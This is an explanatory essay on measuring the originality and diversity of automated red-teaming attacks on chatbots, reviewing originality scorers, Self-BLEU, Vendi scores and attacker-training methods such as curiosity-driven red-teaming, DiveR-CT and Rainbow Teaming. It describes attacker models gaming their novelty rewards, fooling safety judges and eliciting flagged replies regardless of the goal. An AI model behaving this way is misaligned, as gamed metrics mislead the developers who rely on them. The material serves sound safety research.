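When they scored only the core ideas, all three systems ranked the more creative students first, although Ocsai's margin was just short of statistical significance. ChatGPT-4o's average score for its own ideas fell by 1.43 points, which suggests that the extra detail had raised its earlier scores considerably. Domanti and colleagues conclude that the preference for machine answers disappeared once they controlled for elaboration.

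That conclusion depends partly on how they grouped the students. Comparing the better half of the students with all the machine's answers gives the students an advantage. If the two halves gave similar numbers of answers, Ocsai's average for all the students' core ideas would be about 2.63, still below the machine's 2.77. The students and the machine would be level on CLAUS's scores, and the students would be ahead on ChatGPT-4o's. The raters' averages for the full answers were nearly level, at about 2.03 for the students and 1.99 for the machine. By this rough calculation, Ocsai favoured the machine slightly even without the extra detail.

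The human ratings are also a coarse standard for comparison. The raters gave 94% of the answers a 2, so their ranking depends on a small number of answers, and there was little variation for any automated score to match. The raters also didn't rate the core ideas on their own. Perhaps they too would have given "Portable Zen Garden" a lower mark without the sand and the rake. In that case, the systems' higher scores for the full answers would partly reflect originality that the shortened version had lost.

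In an earlier study by Min Tang and colleagues, 202 German university students worked on creative tasks with either another student, the internet or ChatGPT, according to BGR's *Two Humans Are More Creative Than One Human With ChatGPT, Study Shows*. PsyPost's *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* reports that pairs of people produced more original ideas. However, Domanti and colleagues recount that Ocsai gave higher scores to the students who had used ChatGPT. That advantage became significantly smaller when Tang's team adjusted for the number of characters in each answer.

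Vikram Arora and colleagues introduced the core-idea method in 2025 and applied it to answers from students and from ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0. Ocsai still scored the machines' ideas higher than the students'. This may conflict with the newer result less than it seems to, because the rough calculation above also gives the machines higher Ocsai scores when the students are treated as a single group. The higher scores are not necessarily a sign of bias, since the machines' ideas might really have been more original. Only a comparison with human raters can settle that.

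Length therefore explains a good part of the preference, but probably not all of it for every scorer. As with distance scores, a tester can't assume that two texts with the same idea will get the same mark.

### How experts and models reach a judgement

A scorer can agree with people about originality while judging it differently. In *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?*, Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences using solutions to science and engineering problems, such as how to help people with learning impairments retain information. At least three raters with engineering training had already scored the solutions for originality, and those scores served as the correct answers.

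The researchers recruited 80 people with degrees in science or engineering and analysed the ratings of the 72 who passed quality checks. Each participant rated the originality of up to 15 solutions, explained the ratings in a sentence or two, and then rated how uncommon, remote and clever each solution was. About half first saw three example solutions with scores of 1, 3 and 5. Two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, did the same task with and without the examples.

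| | Experts | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the correct scores, without examples | .44 | .60 and .67 |
| Agreement with the correct scores, with examples | .47 | .74 and .76 |
| Correlations among originality, uncommonness, remoteness and cleverness | .45 to .67 | Up to .99 |

The models were more accurate than the experts, and three examples helped the models a lot but hardly helped the experts. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts because one person's ratings contain random error that repeated or averaged ratings would reduce. With examples, though, GPT-4o mini's ratings for the separate qualities became almost interchangeable with its originality ratings, while the experts treated those qualities and originality as related but different, as creativity researchers do.

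Without examples, GPT-4o mini's originality scores followed uncommonness and remoteness more closely than cleverness. When experts saw examples, their originality scores followed remoteness less closely. Experts without examples used more comparisons in their explanations, such as "better" or "worse". Laverghetta and colleagues suggest that experts without examples had to search their memories for similar solutions, while those with examples could spend more effort on judging whether a solution was clever.

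The models' explanations were more uniform than the experts', but they are poor evidence of how the models arrived at their scores. The prompt asked for all four ratings and the explanation in one reply, with originality first, so the originality rating may have influenced the other three. Laverghetta and colleagues used only one prompt and acknowledge that its structure may have affected the results. Both models are also old, and a newer one might distinguish between the qualities.

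When a scorer merges these qualities, a tester can't easily see why an attack scored highly. Asking for help with a crossword clue about rain is a clever way to get the museum's chatbot to mention the weather, but it isn't very remote from the subject. If the scorer gives it a 4 on every quality, the tester learns no more from the four ratings than from one.

### Why a ready-made scorer is a poor judge of attacks

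Scoring models often transfer badly even to closely related tasks. CAP gives the example of its drawing scorer, whose correlation with raters was .8 on the drawing task it was trained on and .5 on another. Attacking a chatbot differs much more from listing uses for a brick than one drawing task does from another. Ocsai lets people enter their own task, so a tester could type "attacks on a museum chatbot" and get plausible-looking scores from 1 to 5. But *FAQ about Ocsai 1.5* says Ocsai's developers had not evaluated how well that version works on new tasks.

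Ocsai's confidence measure may not solve this. Its developers tested it on more than 20,000 answers to the Alternate Uses Task and found that low-confidence scores were less accurate. But a model can give a wrong score with high confidence when an input is unlike anything in its training data, so a high-confidence score for an attack would still need checking against human ratings.

Even a perfect Ocsai score would not measure what the museum needs to measure, because Ocsai receives an object and a use but no reference set. Its scores depend on past raters' judgments of what is common and on its underlying model's training text. Like distance from the harmful request, its score would be nearly the same for the museum's first question about clothes and its 800th. Prompted models have an advantage here because a tester can include a list of known strategy clusters in the prompt, but none of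 the studies above tested whether this makes the scores track novelty relative to the list.

The preference for machine style is more serious, because in red-teaming the attacker and the scorer may be versions of the same model. Suppose the museum compares its attacker with human testers. If the scorer behaves like ChatGPT-4o in the shoe and fork study, the attacker could score higher just by writing fuller messages, and the museum might wrongly conclude that it no longer needs the testers. The same bias could distort a comparison between two attackers if one shares the scorer's style.

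Training an attacker on these scores would make this worse, as it would with rarity or distance scores. If detail raises the scores, the attacker can most easily raise its own by adding detail to the same question about clothes. Choosing a scorer from a different company would remove one source of bias, but CLAUS's preference for ChatGPT-4o's answers suggests that some bias would remain.

Scoring only the core idea might help, but it is riskier for attacks than for uses of a shoe. The summary "Ask about a crossword clue" keeps the trick that makes the message original, but in other attacks the trick may lie in the exact wording or sentence order, which a summary removes. A tester could score both the full attack and its summary, then have a person look at the attacks whose scores differ most.

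### What retraining on attacks would take

A scoring model for attacks would need its own rated examples. Patterson and colleagues say a new model requires thousands of rated responses for each task. Their scorer for design problems is probably a better guide than CLAUS, because design solutions, like attacks, are proposals for achieving a stated goal. The design scorer used 8,477 solutions and a pool of 20 raters, and its scores correlated with the raters' at .78 for creativity and .63 for effectiveness.

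A laboratory that wants three ratings for each of 5,000 attacks needs 15,000 ratings. Laverghetta and colleagues allowed 30 minutes for 15 solutions, including the explanations, or two minutes per solution. At that rate, the ratings would take 500 hours from people who know the published attacks. That is expensive but feasible for a large developer, or for several sharing the cost. The museum would do better to prompt a general model and check its scores on a few hundred rated attacks.

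The collection should include attacks written by people and by several models, because a scorer trained on only one source may score the others inaccurately. Raters should see the attacks mixed together and use more of the scale than the raters in the shoe and fork study did. If 94% of the attacks get a 2, a scoring model can achieve a small average error by predicting 2 every time, but it will miss the few attacks the laboratory most wants to find.

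Splitting the attacks at random would make the final test too easy. With CLAUS's proportions, about 560 of the museum's 800 clothing questions would go into training and 160 into the test, so the model could do well by learning that clothing questions are unoriginal. Removing exact duplicates wouldn't help if every question were worded slightly differently. The laboratory should keep whole strategy clusters, and preferably all the attacks from at least one attacker, out of training and use them for the test. This would show how the scorer handles an idea or a style that wasn't in its training data, which is when an originality score is most useful.

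The training data should contain gibberish too. Patterson and colleagues had trained their drawing scorer only on valid drawings, so it might have given high marks to scribbles. They added 7,194 invalid drawings with a score of 0 and trained it again. The correlation with raters was .94 on the new test set, mostly because scribbles are easy to recognise. On valid drawings alone it was .80, about the same as before. A laboratory that adds random strings to its attacks should therefore report the results for readable attacks separately. It should also not give every strange string a 0, or the scorer would learn to give low scores to those that work as attacks.

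## Measuring how varied a set of attacks is

A rater who sees attacks one at a time can give high marks to a thousand attacks that all share one idea, and the average mark won't reveal the repetition. This is a risk with attacker models because there is good evidence that language models write answers that look creative individually but resemble one another.

### Creative one at a time

In *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026) compared people's responses with GPT-5-mini's on three tasks: college admissions essays, uses for a brick or a knife, and advice to a student whose roommate steals food from the pizzeria where they both work.

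EDGE (Expansion of Divergent Generative Expression) scores how far a response extends the range of ideas in a pool. A program turns the responses into embeddings and groups them into clusters. A response scores high if it lies far from the dense clusters or belongs only weakly to any one of them. Many uses for a brick, for example, cluster around building something or weighing something down. Breaking the brick up to make dye is far from both clusters, and stacking bricks for a game of Jenga falls between them.

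Moon and colleagues repeatedly pooled 120 human responses with 120 from the model. On all three tasks, the human responses scored higher on EDGE on average, by .99 to 1.30 standardised units. They then tested how strongly EDGE was related to creativity ratings from automated scorers, which judge each response on its own.

| Task | Relationship in people's responses | Relationship in GPT-5-mini's responses |
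|---|---|---|
| Admissions essays | .67 | .05 |
| Uses for a brick or knife | .45 | −.11 |
| Advice about the roommate | .54 | .11 |

The human responses that scored high for creativity tended to be the ones that added variety to the pool, but the creativity score was almost useless for finding such responses among the model's.

Programs assigned these creativity scores and may account for part of the difference. CLAUS scored the brick and knife answers. In the shoe and fork study, it favoured ChatGPT-4o's full answers when the human raters did not. Inaccurate scores for machine-written text would weaken the relationship even if the model's ideas were varied. Whatever the cause, high automated scores for single attacks are not evidence that the set is varied.

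Using many models did not solve the problem. When 66 language models each gave ten uses for a brick, people's ideas still extended the pool by 1.51 units. People who worked with GPT-4 extended it less than people who worked alone. Human raters found the ideas that the models missed at least as original as people's other ideas. Human testers might similarly find worthwhile attacks that a panel of attacker models would miss, although the study did not include attacks.

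### How similar is too similar?

The best-known evidence that models repeat themselves and one another comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers per model to each. They computed the cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request was above .8. Answers from different models had average similarities of .71 to .82. Two models from the same company sometimes wrote identical mottos for a social media page.

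Whether a similarity of .8 is high depends on what varied answers would score. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of about .1, which Jiang and colleagues give only as a reference for the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison in the original answers. They took pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of .70 to .72, because both answers are in the same language, on the same topic and in much the same style.

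Between 20% and 32% of these different-idea pairs exceeded .8. In the original study, 61% of all same-request pairs did so, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So some of the repetition is real, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same request.

Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers from newer models and in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from the original study. Rare alternatives made up most of the rest. This range is narrow, but people's answers might be just as narrow, since the river is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of those they received.

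A red-teaming exercise has the same baseline problem, because attacks that pursue one goal will be fairly similar however varied their methods are. The museum could estimate its baseline by asking testers to pick out pairs of messages that work in different ways, then measuring how similar the two messages in each pair are.

### Four measures and a worked case

Red-teaming researchers mostly use four kinds of measure. The simplest, Self-BLEU, counts shared words. BLEU comes from machine translation, where it measures how much of a text's wording also occurs in reference texts. Self-BLEU uses the rest of the set as the references. For a set *X* of *n* attacks,

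Self-BLEU(*X*) = (1/*n*) × sum over *i* of BLEU(*x*ᵢ, all the other attacks in *X*)

Researchers usually report one minus this number, so that a higher score means more variety. BLEU can compare single words or longer sequences, and the choice affects the score. With single words, "Tell me about the garden" and "Tell me about the flood" share four of their five words, so their diversity is .20. "What should I wear today?" and "Which clothes suit this afternoon?" have no words in common, so their diversity is 1, although they are the same question.

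Mean pairwise distance uses embeddings instead of words. It averages the semantic distance *d* over all pairs in the set:

mean distance = [2 / (*n*(*n* − 1))] × sum over all pairs of *d*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Distance to the attacker's history measures how far each new attack is from the attacks before it. It scores every attack as it arrives, so it is convenient as a training reward. The program can average the distance over the whole history or over only the nearest few attacks.

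The Vendi score, which Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng introduced in 2022, estimates how many distinct items a set contains. The program fills a table **K** with the similarity of every pair of attacks, with 1 for an attack compared with itself. It divides the table by *n* and computes the eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1 and show how the set divides among independent directions. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

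Vendi score = exp(−sum of λᵢ log λᵢ)

Suppose a set has four messages, two identical ones about clothes and two identical ones about the garden, and that the two subjects have nothing in common. There are six pairs. The two pairs of duplicates have a distance of 0 and the other four pairs have a distance of 1, so the mean distance is 4/6 = .67. For the Vendi score, the similarity table is

| | Clothes | Clothes | Garden | Garden |
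|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clothes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Garden | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Garden | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

After division by four, the eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0. Their entropy is log 2, so the Vendi score is 2, which matches the number of ideas. The two measures give quite different results on other sets.

| Set of messages | Mean distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
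| Two ideas, two copies of each | .67 | 2 |
| Two ideas, fifty copies of each | .51 | 2 |
| Four unrelated ideas, one copy of each | 1 | 4 |
| Ten unrelated ideas, one copy of each | 1 | 10 |
| Ten unrelated ideas, 91 copies of one and one copy of each of the others | .17 | 1.65 |

Unlike mean distance, the Vendi score can distinguish four unrelated ideas from ten, but it gives little weight to rare ideas. In the last row, nine ideas occur once each, and together they add only .65 to the score. For a museum that wants to find new faults, those nine messages may be more useful than the other 91.

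These examples also assume that different ideas have a similarity of 0. If ten different ideas have a similarity of .7 to one another, as Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers to the same request, their mean distance is .30 and their Vendi score is about 3.2 instead of 10. A tester therefore shouldn't read a Vendi score from ordinary embeddings as a count of ideas.

### Paying attackers to be different

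Perez and colleagues rewarded the attacker for eliciting offensive replies and penalized it for drifting too far from the original model's writing style, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from repeating one successful question.

In 2024, Zhang-Wei Hong and colleagues proposed curiosity-driven red-teaming, which adds rewards for novelty. The attacker gets a larger reward when an attack's words and meaning differ from those of earlier attacks, a bonus for less predictable wording, and a penalty for gibberish. Two later groups reran both methods to compare them with their own. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *DiveR-CT*, attacked a small chat model based on GPT-2. At OpenAI, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, attacked GPT-4 Turbo.

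| Attacker's reward | Success, Zhao | Mean distance, Zhao | Success, Beutel | Mean distance, Beutel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success alone | 89% | .03 | 96% | .02 |
| Curiosity-driven | 87% | .36 | 69% | .08 |
| The group's own method | 87% | .38 | 79% | .14 |

Both groups found almost no variety when they rewarded success alone. Adding novelty rewards increased variety in both studies, but the same curiosity-driven method had a mean distance of .36 in one and .08 in the other. The studies used different embeddings, attackers and targets, so raw distances should only be compared within a study. Curiosity-driven training was also unstable in Beutel and colleagues' study, where success varied widely between three runs.

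Zhao and colleagues identified a fault in the curiosity reward for meaning, which averages an attack's similarity to everything in the history. As the history grows, each new message has less effect on the average. Suppose the history holds 100,000 messages, and the attacker finds an odd one whose average similarity to them is .10. If it sends that message 1,000 times, the average rises only to

(100,000 × .10 + 1,000 × 1) / 101,000 = .109

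The attacker can therefore keep earning nearly the full novelty reward for a message it has already repeated 999 times. In Zhao and colleagues' plots, the curiosity-driven attacker's messages mostly kept moving in one direction instead of spreading out.

They fix this by comparing each attack with only its 16 nearest neighbours in the history, so sixteen copies of the odd message are enough to remove the reward for sending it again. When their method used the full history instead, mean distance rose slightly, from .39 to .41, while the other three diversity measures fell. The differences were small compared with the variation between runs, but the pattern is what one would expect if the attacker had learned to raise the specific measure it was rewarded for.

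Zhao and colleagues also stopped rewarding attacks for being more harmful than necessary. Earlier methods gave more reward when the judge assigned a reply a 96% probability of being unsafe than when it assigned 83%. DiveR-CT instead sets a threshold and rewards novelty as long as the attacks meet it on average. The program gives success more weight when attacks fall below the threshold and less when they exceed it.

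This arrangement let the researchers choose the balance between success and variety. As they raised the threshold from .5 to .9, the success rate rose from 49% to 87% and a rescaled Vendi score fell from .128 to .110. DiveR-CT scored higher than the curiosity-driven attacker on all four main diversity measures at each of three matched success levels.

These scores cover only attacks that the judge counted as successful, so an attacker could raise them by finding many ways to fool the judge. Zhao and colleagues partly checked for this with a second judge not used in training. When the attacker aimed for high success, success rates generally fell under the second judge, but DiveR-CT's fell less than the other methods'.

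Beutel and colleagues instead had a language model write thousands of different goals, then trained the attacker to pursue whichever goal it received. They also let the attacker make several attempts at each goal and rewarded it for differing from the most similar of its earlier attempts.

Since the goals already supplied variety in subject, the researchers wanted this reward to reflect variety in method. Suppose one goal is to make the museum's chatbot mention the weather and another is to make it recommend a rival museum. The program finds the directions in the embeddings that the goals occupy and removes them from each attack's embedding **a**:

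**a**(style) = **a** − **Pa**

Here **P** projects an embedding onto the goal directions. The attacker's variety reward is one minus the highest cosine similarity between the new attack's style embedding and those of its earlier attempts. The full reward multiplies this by scores for success, similarity to an example attack, and brevity, though some factors apply only to certain attempts. Beutel and colleagues included brevity because the attacker could otherwise increase its variety reward by adding arbitrary text.

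Style diversity rose from .38 to .48 when the reward included the style embeddings, while overall diversity stayed about the same (.15 and .14). Success fell from 86% to 79%. Removing the goal may leave tone and word choice as well as the method of attack, so greater style diversity does not necessarily mean more varied strategies.

The variety of goals also somewhat overstates how varied the attacks were. The success rates in the table count any reply that a general moderation program flagged as harmful. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the reply met the specific goal, their multi-step attackers succeeded only 3% of the time. The attackers had mostly learned to elicit replies that the program would flag, regardless of the goal. In a separate experiment on hidden instructions in web pages and tool outputs, where success depended only on whether the target met the specific goal,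 the multi-step attackers succeeded 35% to 42% of the time.

Beutel and colleagues also read some of the attacks and found that the curiosity-driven ones looked "fairly uniform to the human eye", although the measurements had suggested they were fairly diverse.

### Training a target on varied attacks

Developers want varied attacks partly because they expect such attacks to make better training data. Zhao and colleagues tested this by training the small GPT-2 chat model on successful attacks from three attackers: one rewarded only for success, one driven by curiosity and one using DiveR-CT. They paired each attack with one of 50 stock refusals and mixed in twice as many ordinary instructions and answers to preserve the model's general abilities. They did this three times for each attacker, then tested the trained models on three public collections of attacks.

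The models resisted attacks best after training on DiveR-CT's data, less well after the curiosity-driven data, and worst after the data from the attacker rewarded only for success. Their scores on general benchmarks did not drop.

The comparison between DiveR-CT and the curiosity-driven attacker is the most informative, because both had success rates of about 69% and DiveR-CT's attacks were more varied on the four main measures. The curiosity-driven attacks scored slightly higher on two additional measures, based on three-word sequences. But the attacks may also have differed in other ways that affected their usefulness. For example, DiveR-CT's relied more on humour and persuasion, which may have made them more similar to the test attacks. A stronger test would be to draw a varied sample and a repetitive one of the same size from one large pool of attacks, and train a model on each.

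The benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, so they also don't measure whether the trained models refused more harmless requests. This matters because a model can resist every attack by refusing everything. A result from a GPT-2 model also may not hold for current systems, which have had far more safety training.

### Tava's three runs

Tava tracked how varied an attacker's attacks were throughout training. The attacker was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and the target was Microsoft's smaller Phi-4-mini. In each round, the attacker trained twice on its own attempts, rewarded only for success. The target then trained to refuse the attacks that had worked. Each of the three runs lasted 12 rounds.

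To track variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful behaviours that were not in its training set. Attack Diversity Retention (ADR) compares the spread of these attacks with the spread before training:

ADR(*u*) = [sum over *b* of *d*_b(*u*)] / [sum over *b* of *d*_b(0)]

Here *d*_b(*u*) is the mean pairwise distance among the attacks for behaviour *b* after *u* training updates. An ADR of 1 means the attacker has kept its initial spread, and .75 means it has lost a quarter of it. Measuring within each behaviour prevents differences between behaviours from counting as variety. Before training, Tava decided to call an attacker less diverse only if its ADR and the whole 95% confidence interval were below .75 and it had also become more successful.

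| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 4 rounds | 1.08 | .84 | .79 |
| ADR after 8 rounds | .67 | .77 | .79 |
| ADR after 12 rounds | .63 | .61 | .63 |
| 95% interval after 12 rounds | .57 to .70 | .54 to .68 | .57 to .70 |
| First-attempt success before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First-attempt success after 12 rounds | 85% | 58% | 77% |

All three runs first met the criterion after 12 rounds. The decline wasn't steady, because two attackers first became more varied. ADR in run 2 reached 1.66 after its second update, and a tester who had stopped there would have concluded that training increases variety.

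ADR and success were negatively correlated over the course of training (−.84 to −.91). But ADR was just as closely related to the number of updates, so these runs don't establish that success caused the narrowing. Tava also didn't train a comparison attacker, such as one with a diversity reward or one facing a target that never changed.

Longer attacks explain part of the decline. Even before training, long attacks were closer together than short ones, with mean distances of about .20 for the longest third of pairs and .25 for the shortest. By the end of training, the average attack was 1.9 times its original length in run 1, 1.2 times in run 2 and 2.1 times in run 3. Tava therefore also compared distances only between pairs of similar length.

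| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-matched ADR after 12 rounds | .71 | .68 | .72 |
| 95% interval | .61 to .84 | .54 to .751 | .65 to .80 |

Matching for length removes about a fifth of the loss. All three intervals stay below 1, so some narrowing remains. But they all extend above .75, so none of the runs would have met the criterion on this measure. The matching is also rough, because the longest group had no upper limit and by the later stages included nearly all the trained attackers' pairs in runs 1 and 3.

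Tava ended training early, partly for budget reasons and after seeing that the latest results had fallen below the threshold. Stopping at that point makes the intervals somewhat optimistic. The agreement between three runs is still fairly convincing, though all three used the same models and 26 behaviours.

ADR includes failed attacks if they are readable and not refusals. The untrained attackers almost never succeeded on the first attempt, so much of their initial variety was among failed attacks. Losing some of that variety may be harmless. A developer would also want to know how varied the successful attacks were, but the untrained attackers had too few successes for a good comparison.

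### New wording, old strategy

An attacker can improve all these scores by rewording its attacks. In *ToxiPrompt* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a program paraphrases the best attacks from a first stage of training for novelty, scores the paraphrases for novelty, and keeps the top ones as starting points for a second stage. The finished attacker had a Self-BLEU of .03, compared with .23 for the best competing method. It isn't clear how much of this difference came from the paraphrasing, since the training also rewarded low word overlap. But Self-BLEU doesn't distinguish new ways to attack from new wordings of old ones. Neither does Lee and Lee's other diversity measure, Distinct-2, which is the share of two-word sequences that are unique.

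In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite attacks from the point of view of an invented person, such as a political strategist or a yoga instructor. They measured diversity as one minus Self-BLEU on single words, averaged over six target models.

| Method | Success | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Existing method without personas | 15.3% | .592 |
| One fixed expert, a historical revisionist | 25.7% | .580 |
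| One fixed ordinary user, a yoga instructor | 13.3% | .633 |
| A new expert persona where it suits the attack better | 22.3% | .632 |
| A new ordinary-user persona where it suits the attack better | 16.0% | .670 |

Generating new expert personas improved both success and diversity, but each persona brings its own vocabulary. If a yoga instructor, a plumber and a retired pilot each ask the museum's chatbot what to wear, they will exploit the same fault in different words. Deng and colleagues suggest that personal details change an attack's setting without making it more likely to succeed.

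The diversity score can also understate how varied a set of attacks is. Two fixed expert personas lowered the score, which Deng and colleagues attribute to similar wording in attacks from the same persona. A set of attacks that uses several strategies could therefore score low because every attack mentions the same job.

Measures based on embeddings are less sensitive to exact wording, but a change of style can still raise them sharply when the ideas are hardly more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, first with a plain request and then with an instruction to write as a poet known for startling images. They measured the variety of the answers by effective rank, which is closely related to the Vendi score and uses the eigenvalues of the embeddings' covariance matrix. The poet instruction raised the effective rank from 43.7 to 120.2. But when a language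 model sorted the answers by their core idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily have been due to chance.

The instruction did make the most common idea less dominant, and the count of ideas is uncertain because the language model couldn't classify about 40% of the new answers. Still, the near-tripling of the embedding score is poor evidence that the number of ideas came close to tripling.

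Researchers have seldom checked diversity measures against people's judgements. In a 2021 test described by Schaeffer and colleagues, Guy Tevet and Jonathan Berant compared automatic measures with human ratings of variety in content. Distance between sentence embeddings was the most accurate automatic measure, but it was less accurate than human raters. Its accuracy also fell when the researchers removed differences in wording as a clue, so it had partly been detecting variety in wording rather than content.

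For attacks, the greater danger is that one strategy can appear in messages about many subjects. Tava's results suggest that two attackers can have similar diversity scores even when one relies much more on a single strategy. By the last update, run 1 had an ADR of .64 and run 3 had an ADR of .62. But when Tava's program sorted the successful training attacks into its seven strategy families, the largest family accounted for 79% of the successes in run 1 and only 32% in run 3.

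## Counting the kinds of attack found and estimating those missed

A developer who wants to know how many different faults an attacker has found can sort the attacks into kinds and count the kinds. Psychologists do the same with the uses people suggest for a brick, and red-teaming researchers have adapted the method by sorting attacks into a grid. The count depends on where someone draws the boundaries between kinds, and it leaves out kinds nobody has found. Ecologists have a way to estimate how many kinds are missing, but the estimate can be badly wrong if the attacker changes its behavior during the test.

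### Categories and switches

Flexibility, in its older sense, is the number of categories a set of ideas covers, so the score depends on the category boundaries. Grajzel, Acar and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring flexibility*, put "decoration" and "vase" in one category of uses for a bottle and "musical instrument" in another.

Trained raters can agree fairly well on such categories. In *Characterizing Creative Thinking and Creative Achievements*, two people sorted uses for a brick, a newspaper and a shoe, and their agreement was .76 to .85, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But raters can agree on categories that are too wide or too narrow. Grajzel and colleagues point out that someone who treats all animals as one category will get different scores from someone who treats mammals as one, and that the choice is arbitrary.

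The number of categories (flexibility) also rises with the number of answers (fluency). Grajzel and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the two correlated at .79. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because the number of answers equals the number of categories times the average number of answers per category. The museum's first attacker had 800 successes in one category, and the second had 300 in four categories, an average of 75 per category.

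Arithmetic may not fully explain why flexibility scores overlap with fluency and originality scores. In *Is Flexibility More than Fluency and Originality?*, Weiss and Wilhelm (2022) gave 409 adults separate tasks for each of the three, so that no list of answers counted twice. Fluency and originality still accounted for 61% of the differences in flexibility. The remaining differences had no relation to working memory, mental speed or creative activities, and they concluded that flexibility scores added nothing of value about a person. They measured flexibility only by having people make up four-word sentences from given initials, so the result may not hold for tasks such as listing uses for a bottle. It also matters less for attacks, because a museum that learns of four faults instead of one has learned something useful, whatever the count implies about the attacker's talent.

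In its newer sense, flexibility is how often a person switches between categories. Grajzel and colleagues measure this by the distance in meaning between each answer and the next. In their example, "decoration" and "vase" are .28 apart, and "musical instrument" is .93 away. Their method doesn't require anyone to draw up categories, and its scores correlated strongly with the flexibility scores of the Torrance tests.

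*Characterising the Creative Process in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024) used an automated method to compare how people and language models switched between categories of ideas. People who switched more were no more creative, but models that switched more had higher originality scores.

Counting switches between categories is a risky way to measure attacks, though. An attacker that alternates between clothes and the garden for 1,000 messages makes 999 switches and finds two faults. If it sent 500 messages about clothes and then 500 about the garden, it would find the same two faults with one switch. Counting the categories is a better way to measure what an attacker found.

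### A grid with one place for each kind

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) makes categories part of the search for attacks. Its 10 × 10 grid, called an archive, combines ten categories of risk, such as fraud, with ten styles of attack, such as role play. Each of the 100 cells holds the best attack found so far for one combination.

Their method belongs to a family called quality-diversity search, which looks for a collection of solutions that are each good and differ from one another. It adapts an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. After filling the grid with some starting attacks, the program repeats four steps:

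1. **Select.** The program picks an existing attack at random, and picks a different cell for the new attack. It favours cells whose present attacks are weak.
2. **Vary.** A language model rewrites the attack twice, first to fit the new cell's risk category and then to fit its style. If the wording is still too close to the original, the program throws the new attack away.
3. **Evaluate.** The target answers the new attack. Another language model compares this answer with the target's answer to the attack already in the cell, and decides which is more unsafe. It votes several times, with the order of the answers swapped to cancel any preference for the first or second.
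4. **Keep the best.** If the new attack wins, it replaces the old one.

An attack that works in one cell often needs only small changes to work in another, so the search uses old attacks as starting points for new ones. The search did worse when Samvelyan and colleagues wrote every attack from scratch. After 2,000 rounds, the full method had filled its grids with attacks that succeeded about 92% of the time against two Llama models and 98% against two weaker models.

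Two numbers summarise such a grid. Coverage is the share of cells that contain an attack. The QD-score (QD for quality-diversity) is the sum of the attacks' quality scores, where quality is usually a judge's estimate of the probability that the reply was unsafe:

coverage = filled cells / all cells

QD-score = sum of the quality scores in the filled cells

Suppose the museum's chatbot must neither mention the weather nor recommend a rival museum, and the museum considers three styles of attack.

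| | Direct question | Role play | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | .9 | .7 | .8 |
| Rival museum | .6 | Empty | .1 |

Coverage is 5/6, or 83%, and the QD-score is 3.1 out of a possible 6. The puzzle about the rival museum counts fully towards coverage although it almost certainly failed, so a tester should report both numbers, or count only cells whose attacks meet a minimum quality score.

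A full grid can still contain very little variety. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the filter on wording, their program reused its most effective attacks in many cells. The success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but Self-BLEU, a measure of shared wording, rose from .42 to .79. The categories overlap, so nearly the same text can be counted as several kinds of attack. The filter compares each new attack only with its parent, and only by wording, so it would not stop an attacker from rewording one trick for each cell.

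A full grid also misses attacks within its own categories. Samvelyan and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model to refuse the attacks from 12 grids. On 300 attacks from three other grids, the success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the whole search again on the trained model, using the same 100 cells that the training had covered, the success rate reached 39%. One attack per cell evidently doesn't represent everything a cell contains. *RainbowPlus* (2025) therefore keeps every attack that meets its standards for quality and difference in wording.

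### Training attackers to fill the grid

In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) object to measuring the variety of attacks by shared words or embedding distance, because neither reliably reflects strategy. They propose counting what testers care about, which is the harm an attack elicits and how it does so. Their grid of 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles has 154 cells.

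Samvelyan and colleagues searched for individual attacks. Wang and colleagues train attacker models, which can go on writing new attacks afterwards. The program asks an attacker for a particular cell and calculates the reward from three probabilities:

reward = *P*(right risk category) × *P*(right style) × *P*(unsafe reply)

If the judges put these at .9, .5 and .8, the reward is .36. An attack that elicits a very harmful reply earns little if it uses the wrong style, so the attacker can't keep earning high rewards by repeating the same kind of attack. Wang and colleagues divide the styles among four attackers and regularly reassign them according to which styles each attacker produces most. They also store past attacks by cell, so that a successful style can't displace the others from the training data.

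They tested the method in a 2026 revision of the work. The table gives each target's QD-score (out of 154) and coverage.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1 (40%) | 53.2 (66%) | 60.0 (46%) |
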